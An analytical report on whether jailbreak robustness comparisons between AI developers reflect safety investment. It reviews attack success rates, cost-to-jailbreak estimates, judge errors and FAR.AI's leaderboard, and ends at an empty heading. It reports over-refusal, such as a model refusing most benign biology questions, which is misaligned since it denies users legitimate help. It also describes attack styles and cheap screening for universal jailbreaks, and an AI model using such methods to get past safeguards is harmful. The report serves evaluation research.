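# Jailbreak robustness comparisons between AI developers as evidence of safety investment

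## What a jailbreak comparison measures and what it is asked to show

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to give help its developer meant to block. Some models are much harder to jailbreak than others. When FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on four leading models in mid-2026, the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

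Testing companies, academic groups and government institutes all publish comparisons of this kind, which are easily read as a ranking of how seriously each developer takes safety. FAR.AI leans towards that reading. It argues that "security today is a choice", because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack and other developers already run defences against those classes in their own products. That may well be right, but the argument judges an organisation by a number about its model, and that step is the hardest to justify.

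### Safeguards and their layers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from models. Developers combine several of them. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or responses and block the dangerous ones. Monitoring tracks what users and models do, sometimes including the model's reasoning before it answers. Account controls determine what each user can access, for instance by giving vetted researchers a version with some classifiers switched off.

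An outside tester usually sees only the combined result of all these layers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a rare exception. OpenAI let SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, test several variants of the model before release, some with the biological classifiers disabled. One test measured whether the model would help evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. Every variant refused 100% of the requests with production safeguards on, but an early variant refused only 2.1% with the classifiers off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even without the classifiers. An ordinary customer would have seen a perfect record without knowing that a single layer was responsible for nearly all of it. OpenAI supplied a corrected variant after SecureBio reported the problem.

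Layers also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison, recorded how often each developer's system blocked a plainly harmful request before the model began to answer. Anthropic's system for Claude Fable 5 blocked 100% of these requests in every subject. Google's system for Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at least 97% in biology but below 3% in chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks and radiological or nuclear threats. Google evidently screened requests about biology before the model answered, but did almost no such screening in the other subjects.

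### How testers put a comparison together

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak test needs a set of harmful requests, a method of attack that alters those requests or the system's settings, a target system, and a judge (the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success). The tester then combines the judge's verdicts into a summary figure. Each part involves choices, as FAR.AI's test illustrates.

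FAR.AI's test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber harms. It used 1,500 attacks, all static, meaning that the tester fixes them in advance and does not adjust them to the target's replies. FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to those replies. Its head, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Three automated graders judged the responses, and a response counted only if all three passed it. Together they agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 sampled responses.

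The target of the attacks needs to be chosen as carefully as the rest of the comparison. FAR.AI tested all four models through their developers' own interfaces, with whatever safeguards the developers had in place. An open-weight model can't be held to those conditions, because anyone can download it and run it without the developer's classifiers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index covering dozens of models, therefore tests proprietary models through the developers' services and open-weight models locally, without classifiers. This is realistic about what a motivated attacker would face, but it also means that part of any gap between the two groups comes from the decision to publish the weights.

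The most familiar of three common summary figures is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. It can be calculated per attempt or per request. Suppose a tester attacks each of 20 forbidden requests ten times, and the judge counts 30 of the 200 attempts as successes, spread across 12 of the requests. The ASR is 15% per attempt and 60% per request, where a request counts if at least one attempt on it succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of a break within one attempt. On its test of chemical misuse, the figure in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

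Cost to jailbreak is the money an attacker must spend to find a jailbreak that works. This usually means a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that succeeds on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", and FAR.AI used 75%. Suppose a query costs ten cents and checking a candidate jailbreak takes 20 queries, or $2. If one candidate in 50 works, the attacker can expect to spend about $100. If a tester tries 1,500 candidates and none works, they can report only a lower bound. With 95% confidence, fewer than about one candidate in 500 works, so finding one would cost at least about $1,000 on average. Timm and colleagues calculate their figures in roughly this way, with corrections for attackers who first screen candidates cheaply and for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. The lower bound rises with the number of candidates tried, so it depends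 on the tester's budget as well as on the model.

Time to jailbreak measures how many hours experts need to break a model. If a team breaks one model in 20 minutes and needs five hours for another, the second took 15 times as long. Davies (2025) uses this measure in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, and calls it "pretty rough". For example, the talk reports that the team broke one model in about ten minutes, but it used a public attack it already knew, and a team without that knowledge might have taken far longer.

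### Robustness and willingness

A model can give dangerous help in response to a plain request, without any jailbreak. Refusing such requests and resisting jailbreaks are separate properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Timm and colleagues tested the same models with and without attacks. Without attacks, they put each of 360 requests to each model ten times and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one and Claude Fable 5 none. Gemini and GPT did equally well by this measure, but they differed sharply under attack. Of 500 attacks composed by an experienced tester, 231 were universal jailbreaks against Gemini in at least one domain, and none were against GPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern on another benchmark,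 where several leading models earned good or very good ratings under normal use and all the models tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

Over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of legitimate requests, is also a real drawback of strong safeguards. A developer that accepts more of it can get a better safety score while frustrating its customers. A model that refused everything would never help with a harmful request but would be useless, which is why Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows how models respond to hazardous and benign biology questions. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous questions but answered only 37.3% of those that were benign or close to the boundary. A week later it answered 56.7%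 of them and still refused nearly all the hazardous ones.

### Investment and culture

People who say that a jailbreak score shows how much a developer cares about safety may mean its safety investment or its safety culture. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time a developer devotes to preventing harm. Safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with other goals.

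An organisation can buy the first, but the second, a safety culture, is harder to acquire. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating culture as a component that engineers can install, like an operating system. On this account, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate, such as whether a junior pilot may override a senior one when safety demands it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that auditors should check whether a developer actively searches for hidden faults before they cause an incident, since having safety policies is not enough to show a safety culture.

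A developer could rank near the top of a jailbreak test on biology while neglecting other parts of safety. Suppose it fears a ban on its product if the model ever helps someone make a pathogen, so it hires fifty engineers, builds an excellent biology classifier and pays to run it on every request. Meanwhile, its managers release a new model over the objections of the staff who tested it, and nobody has examined whether the model could be used for fraud or stalking. An engineer who finds a hole in the classifier a week before launch keeps quiet for fear of being punished like the last person who spoke up.

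The company is invented, but real models can also be protected unevenly. Davies reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful content, and attributes the difference to dedicated investment in a subset of misuse. We can't infer anything about the company's culture from this, since a careful organisation might well guard first against the harm that could kill the most people. Conversely, a small developer might score poorly on robustness because it cannot afford a first-rate classifier, even if its staff readily stop a release over a serious fault.

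### Why outsiders want the indicator

Outsiders look to jailbreak scores for evidence of a developer's effort or culture because they mostly cannot examine those directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, largely from public documents. It also sends the companies a survey to fill the gaps, but only five returned it. The index judges developers' stated commitments to be an unreliable proxy for what they do. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably on paper, but the index faults the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

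Ratings of culture rest on even weaker evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% for having a strong "risk culture". It supports this score only with passages from the company's own published framework, such as a promise to embed risk-aware practices in daily work, which show what the company is willing to write rather than how it operates.

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, even if the developer does not disclose its safety budget. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers publish results on their own safeguards in their own terms, usually in comparison with their previous model, so buyers and regulators cannot compare companies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, likewise finds no agreed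 way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. The Future of Life Institute already includes models' safety benchmark scores in the grades it gives companies, alongside governance and treatment of whistleblowers.

### From a score to a judgement on a developer

Spelled out, the inference from a jailbreak comparison to a developer's character has four steps:

1. There is a measured gap. In a particular test, one developer's model was easier to jailbreak than another's.
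2. The gap in robustness is real. The first model would also be easier to jailbreak with other attacks and other requests of the kind that matter.
3. The gap comes from effort. The first developer invested less in safeguards.
4. The gap in effort comes from culture. The first developer invested less because it gives safety less weight when safety is costly.

The first step is a matter of record. The second is an inference, as Chouldechova and colleagues insist, because an ASR only estimates something broader, and precision doesn't help if it estimates the wrong thing. The third has some direct support. Davies credits the improvement in safeguards mainly to targeted investment by developers and only slightly to models becoming more capable, and Timm and colleagues note that the most robust safeguards in their test appear to have taken more than a year of repeated work. The fourth is the weakest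 because, as the imaginary developer illustrates, a company can fund a classifier out of fear of a ban as readily as out of conscience.

Four rival explanations could produce a measured gap with little or no difference in investment or culture behind it.

The choice of attacks may favour one model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time when made in a single message and 73% of the time when spread over several turns. GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with cyberattacks.

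If a tester compares one developer's new model with another's old one, the models' ages may explain the gap in robustness. Davies describes two models released six months apart, the earlier of which took ten minutes to jailbreak and the later more than seven hours.

Developers have different product policies, so a model that answers a contested request may be doing what its developer intended. Artificial Analysis tries to avoid this problem by testing only for harms that nearly everyone condemns.

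Patching speed affects scores because developers keep changing safeguards after release, in part to stop known jailbreaks, so the result depends on the test date. When SecureBio re-ran its hazardous biology questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 46% to 74%, while Grok 4.7's fell from 88.5% to about 80% within roughly a month. But fast patching can itself reflect safety investment, since finding and fixing weaknesses quickly takes staff and attention, and a developer that does it well arguably deserves the better score.

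## When two attack success rates can be compared

Before explaining why one developer's model resists attack better than another's, we need to know that the two attack success rates measure the same thing, and often they don't. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that many published claims about which system is safer compare unlike quantities or rest on poor measurements. They draw an analogy to clinical trials.

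A reader who ranks developers by attack success rate (ASR) claims more than the test results show. The reader assumes that the ranking would hold for attacks nobody tried in the test, and that ASR is the right measure of safety. Judging a medical treatment by a trial requires similar assumptions. Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to a standard treatment or a new one, and after three years 40% survive on the standard treatment and 65% on the new one. Anyone who then calls the new treatment better assumes that patients outside the trial would fare the same way, and that three-year survival is the right measure of a treatment, whatever its side effects and cost.

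### What a success rate estimates

On this account, an ASR estimates a probability, and testers must specify which probability before they can estimate it well. To do so, they need success criteria, a distribution of goals, and attack conditions. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful help. The distribution of goals is the whole range of harmful requests the testers care about, and the test set is a sample from it. The attack conditions are what the attacker knows, what they can change, and how many tries they get. A different choice on any of these gives a different probability for the same model.

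Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities would be worth comparing even if we knew them exactly. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it recruited. Measurement validity means that the test estimates the probabilities it is meant to estimate. If the researchers followed both groups for three years but lost touch with some patients on the new treatment and recorded them all as alive, they would be comparing the same quantity in both groups, but their survival estimate for the new treatment would be too high if any of those patients had died.

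Chouldechova and colleagues hold that running an identical test on every model is neither sufficient nor necessary to satisfy both requirements. A developer may have trained its latest model on the test's questions, in which case the score no longer means what it meant for the previous model. Conversely, someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs different questions in English and French, but can still compare the results if the definition of toxic speech is the same. By the same reasoning, a tester can compare models under adaptive attacks, which never send two models exactly the same messages, if the goals, budget and standard of success are the same.

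### One attempt or many

Coherence fails most easily over the number of attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. Call the chance of success on one attempt p, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, the chance that K attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K, and the chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

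1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker will succeed at least once about 60% of the time in 90 tries and 98% of the time in 392, even though the model is equally robust in each case.

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who tested their own jailbreak method against an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues used the description of the experiment to count the outputs. Huang's team generated one output per request for the established method. For their own, they tried 49 settings for sampling the model's output, drew eight responses under each, and had a scoring program pick the most promising of the 392. The 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often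 a single response does. The new method may still be better, but these two figures can't show that because they measure different things, as two-year and three-year survival rates do.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness of the output. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and repeated tries can turn a small chance into a success. They also gave the 7B version of Llama 2 160 unaltered requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each at high randomness. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, which is close to the 88% that the best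 jailbreak in Chu's study reached on the same model, though with a different judge.

The formula applies to a single request, but the ASR in a table is an average over many. For example, two models could both have an ASR of 10% on a single attempt. Against the first, every request has a 10% chance of success. Against the second, one request in ten always works and the others never do. After ten attempts per request, the first model's ASR is 65% and the second's is still 10%. Models with the same single-attempt ASR can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist repeated attempts.

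*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this unevenness by assuming that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts K is large, the share of requests not yet jailbroken then shrinks in proportion to K^−α, where α depends on how many requests have a success probability near zero. This is far slower than the simple formula predicts. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Of two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower ASR after one attempt had the higher ASR by the fifteenth.

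Commercial models follow the slower curve too, at least for prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a message or in material an agent reads, meant to turn the agent against its rules or its user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks of this kind got past Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. Starting from 4.7%, the simple formula would give 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. The formula overestimates the increase, but the measured rate still grew thirteenfold between one attempt and 100, with no change in the model.

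A table that mixes success rates for different numbers of attempts can reverse the order of two developers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's own tests of its models and its competitors'. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time in one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 5.9% of the time within 15. At 15 attempts, Sol's rate was more than three times Sonnet 5's, but comparing Sol's 3.1% with Sonnet 5's 5.9% would make Sol look about twice as robust. This mistake is easy to make because developers measure success rates differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figure for Sol against instructions hidden in tool material as 3.77%, which counts single attempts in OpenAI's own test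 environments.

### Errors by the judge

Even if two tests ask the same question, the judge may answer it wrongly, and may do so more often for one model than for another. Let a be the true success rate. The judge recognises some fraction of the real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and mistakenly counts some fraction of the failures as successes, its false positive rate (FPR). On average, then, the tester will report

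E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems against which attacks actually succeed half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, its true positive rate is 0.76 and its false positive rate is 0.16, so the reported attack success rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second, those rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the reported rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The second system looks clearly less safe, but the entire difference comes from the judge. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy would not have revealed this, since it is the same for both systems.

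A tester who knows the judge's TPR and FPR for each model can recover the true success rate by subtracting the FPR from the reported rate and dividing by TPR − FPR, which gives 0.5 for both systems. This correction matters most for the most robust models. Suppose 1% of attacks on a model truly succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. The tester will report a success rate of about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes will be false positives.

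Judges do err more often on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same earlier work, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. Under a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 24% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

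*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures the unevenness against 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one widely used judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27B version of Google's Gemma, where guessing would have scored 50%. These scores are lower than an ordinary test would produce, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The sample is still relevant to ASRs, since they count only flagged responses.

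Judge errors also build up with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and those mistakes are independent, a tester who makes 50 attempts per request will record a success on 39.5% of requests against a model that never produced a harmful response. With an error rate of 0.2%, the figure would be 9.5%. A difference in judge error rates too small for most validation exercises to detect could therefore separate two perfectly robust models by 30 points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a case in which the attack with the most attempts had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

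### The same attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), from the universities of Oldenburg and Chalmers, reports an experiment on how much the judge and the budget matter together. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with 50 harmful requests, and three judges assessed the responses. The first, keyword matching, counted any response without stock refusal phrases as a success. The second, a trained classifier, gave each response a risk score. The third, the strictest on paper, was a larger model, Qwen3 30B, which followed written instructions to check whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. The table gives the share of the 150 combinations of request and model that each judge counted as successes.

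| Attack type | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 30B with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most effective of the eight attacks when scored by keyword matching and the least effective when scored by Qwen3 30B. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. The judges can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict, since the classifier labeled none of the fictional scenario cases successful, while Qwen3 30B labeled more than a third successful. Nobody had checked Qwen3 30B against human labels for this task, so its verdicts can't be treated as ground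 truth for the other judges.

Changing the budget reversed a ranking even with the same judge. Against Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time with only one. When both were allowed up to five, the fictional scenario succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. Nguyen and colleagues also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could start, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

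They also gave Llama 2 the 50 requests without any attack. With one try per request, none succeeded under any judge. With 100 tries per request, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3 30B, while one author who read the responses informally put it at about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text with a few relevant words.

Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the easiest model to break and Llama 2 the hardest under every judge in the study. The size of the gap varied more with the judge. Vicuna's average ASR was roughly twice Llama 2's under keyword matching and the classifier, and almost five times as high under Qwen3 30B. This is a serious uncertainty for anyone who wants to infer developers' effort from the size of the gap between them.

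Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, isolates the judge's effect more cleanly by giving eight judges the same 900 responses and the same written categories. The share they labelled as compliance with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Most of the spread came from three small judges that labelled harmful answers "evasive" when they were presented as fiction or history. Without those three, the highest figure was still twice the lowest. On a second set of 900 responses, one of the small judges found no compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of items because most of the responses were obvious refusals. A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence that a judge can detect jailbreaks. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses the judge put in each category, which requires no extra testing and lets readers spot a suspicious zero.

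### What small open models can show about frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters, far weaker than anything the leading developers sell. They can still show that the choice of judge or budget can overturn a ranking, and the two formulas hold for systems of any size. Experimenters also need to keep the model, settings and responses fixed, which is much easier with models they run on their own computers.

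The results from small models don't show how large the distortions are in a comparison of, say, Claude with Gemini, because the small models ran without separate classifiers or account controls. Someone who sends a commercial service the same forbidden request 100 times may lose the account long before one of the attempts works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out proprietary models partly because harmful queries so often led to suspended accounts. Repeated attempts may therefore gain less against a well-guarded service than against Llama 2 without such safeguards. Judge error may matter more, however, because success rates against the best-guarded systems are low and false alarms make up a larger part of a low rate.

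Some gaps are too wide for any of this to explain. Grading error could account for the gap FAR.AI found between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol only if the graders had misread most of one model's responses to hundreds of attacks and hardly any of the other's. A gap of a few percentage points between two developers is much less reliable.

### Settings, access route and date

An attack can be run with different settings, and papers usually report only the most successful one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of a single attack on 100 requests. Against Mistral 7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of requests and the average variant on 16%, while every request succeeded with at least one variant. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the best variant succeeded on 17% and the average variant on 3%, while 43% of requests succeeded with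 at least one. Mistral was more vulnerable on all three measures, but the attack's success rate against it was nearly five times the rate against Llama with the best variant, and only a little over twice the rate if the attacker could try all 36.

Attack success rates also depend on a model's settings. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, they succeeded 17.8% of the time in one attempt without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A table could list any of these numbers as the score for Claude Opus 4.6. Cisco has called on developers to document how reasoning modes, temperature (which controls randomness) and guardrail levels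 affect safety, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Attack success rates also depend on how the tester reaches the model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The claude.ai system prompt includes safety rules. If a tester reaches one developer's model through its consumer app and another's through the programming interface without a system prompt, the gap between the two success rates will partly reflect the difference in access.

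Finally, if the judge runs on a commercial model, the test date matters for the judge as well as for the target. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) finds that a provider's updates can shift a judge's scores, so two tables made months apart may have used different versions of the same judge.

### A checklist for cross-developer tables

A table that ranks developers by ASR should meet these conditions, or say where it falls short:

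- The tester pursued the same harmful goals against every model, and helping with them would break each developer's rules.
- Every model faced the same number of attempts per goal, and every figure uses the same unit. Dziemian (2026), for example, gives rates from a Gray Swan competition as a share of more than 272,000 attempts, which no one should place beside a share of goals.
- Reasoning mode, temperature, tools and safeguards were as alike as the products allow, and the table states which attack settings the tester tried as well as which worked best.
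- The tester used the same access route for every model, with or without a system prompt.
- The tests took place close together, and the table gives the date and version of each model and of the judge.
- People labelled a sample of each model's responses, and the table reports the judge's true and false positive rates for each model separately, along with how often the judge changes its verdict when it sees the same response again.

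## Controlled tests that run the same attacks on several developers' models

Sending the same attacks to several developers' models and scoring every reply with one judge avoids most of the mismatches that spoil comparisons between separate studies, but the ranking can still depend on which attacks the tester chose. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard found a wide gap between two pairs of models. Cisco, which sells AI security products, and researchers at the data company Appen ran other attacks on models from overlapping sets of developers, so we can check how much of FAR.AI's ranking stays the same when the attacks change.

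### How FAR.AI built and filtered its attacks

Half of FAR.AI's 360 harmful requests seek specific technical content that has little legitimate use, even when phrased innocently. The other half state a harmful aim openly and ask for less detail. Two outside experts rated each technical request and largely agreed about biology, nuclear material and cyberattacks. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have industrial uses.

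Timm and colleagues also asked each model to classify the requests as harmful or safe, and counted a blocked question as "harmful". Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 360 as harmful, and Grok 4.5 classified all but one as harmful. Differences in product policy are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps in this test. When an attack on Gemini or Grok succeeded, the model was nearly always helping with a request it classified as harmful.

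The researchers assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They reworked published attacks because developers tend to patch the exact wording of any attack that circulates widely. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million valid combinations of the blocks. One experienced tester put together another 500, favouring blocks that usually work but not tailoring the attacks to any particular model.

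Testing 1,500 attacks with 360 requests on four models would take more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it, for that model and domain, if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that were left on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54, or 75%. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the filter discards few real universal jailbreaks.

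The test conditions were nearly identical. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models. In the first stage, it ran Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning level and Gemini and Grok at their highest. Timm and colleagues say more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the difference in reasoning levels helped Gemini and Grok, so it cannot explain why they did worse.

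### Universal jailbreaks found

| Model | Random search (1,000 attacks) | Expert-composed (500 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attack counts here as a universal jailbreak if it passed the 75% threshold in at least one domain. Among the random attacks, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks against Grok and 1.8% against Gemini, which makes Grok look 3.5 times as vulnerable. Among the expert's attacks, the shares were 77% and 46%, a ratio of 1.7. Grok was more vulnerable in both cases, but the ratio halved when the expert chose the combinations instead of a random number generator. The expert's attacks succeeded more often, but they mostly did best against the same models and domains as the random attacks. Across the ten pairs of model and domain, Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93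 between the success rates of random and expert attacks.

The results also depend on the domain tested. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology against any of the four models, so a leaderboard restricted to biology would have shown a four-way tie. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, obscures this by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested", although no attack on Grok 4.5 reached the threshold in biology.

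### Where the dollar figures come from

Two different calculations produced FAR.AI's best-known figures, which are $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $58 and $278 are averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. This average makes a model look cheaper to break if many of its jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, and it is undefined for a model with no known jailbreaks.

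The appendix to their report therefore estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one universal jailbreak. This attacker tries candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on a larger sample, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × R

Here c is the average price of a query and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen. Confirmation takes 103 queries, the smallest sample that gives an attack that works on 75% of requests at most a 5% chance of acceptance and one that works on 85% at least an 80% chance. N is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the expected number that pass both the screen and the confirmation. R corrects for near-copies. It equals 1 if the successful candidates have nothing in common and grows as they overlap.

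Suppose a query costs four cents and one candidate in ten passes the screen. The attacker uses an average of 17.5 queries per candidate, which cost 70 cents. If ten candidates in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker expects to try 100 of them and spend $70. If the successes overlap enough to make R equal to 2, the estimate rises to $140.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
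|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The two methods give different results for where Grok is weakest. In the launch announcement, cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the second method it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok has a known universal jailbreak. A likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks are similar, which lowers the average cost per jailbreak but does much less to help an attacker find the first one.

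When nobody has found a universal jailbreak, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to about 3 instead. If a pool contained three working candidates on average, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so they can say with 95% confidence that the true number is no higher than three.

However, their formula does not seem to yield $14,200 in every cell of the table. Nearly every candidate fails the screen against Claude Fable 5, so an attacker who screens should use about eight queries per candidate, compared with 103 for one who doesn't. Screening should therefore make the lower bound about thirteen times smaller, but Timm and colleagues report $14,200 in both cases. They also report it for all four models in biology, even though the formula depends on each model's price per query. If $14,200 is the bound without screening, the bound with screening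 would be nearer $1,100.

This matters for the claim of a hundredfold gap because screening makes Grok and Gemini much cheaper to break. Without it, Grok's median cost across the five domains is $925 and Gemini's is $3,300, so a lower bound of $14,200 is about 15 times Grok's cost and four times Gemini's. The real gaps could be far larger, but the test doesn't firmly establish a factor of 100. The order is more secure, because it held when Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the universality threshold and several other assumptions. Each time, Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and Claude and GPT stayed at the bound.

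### What a score of zero leaves open

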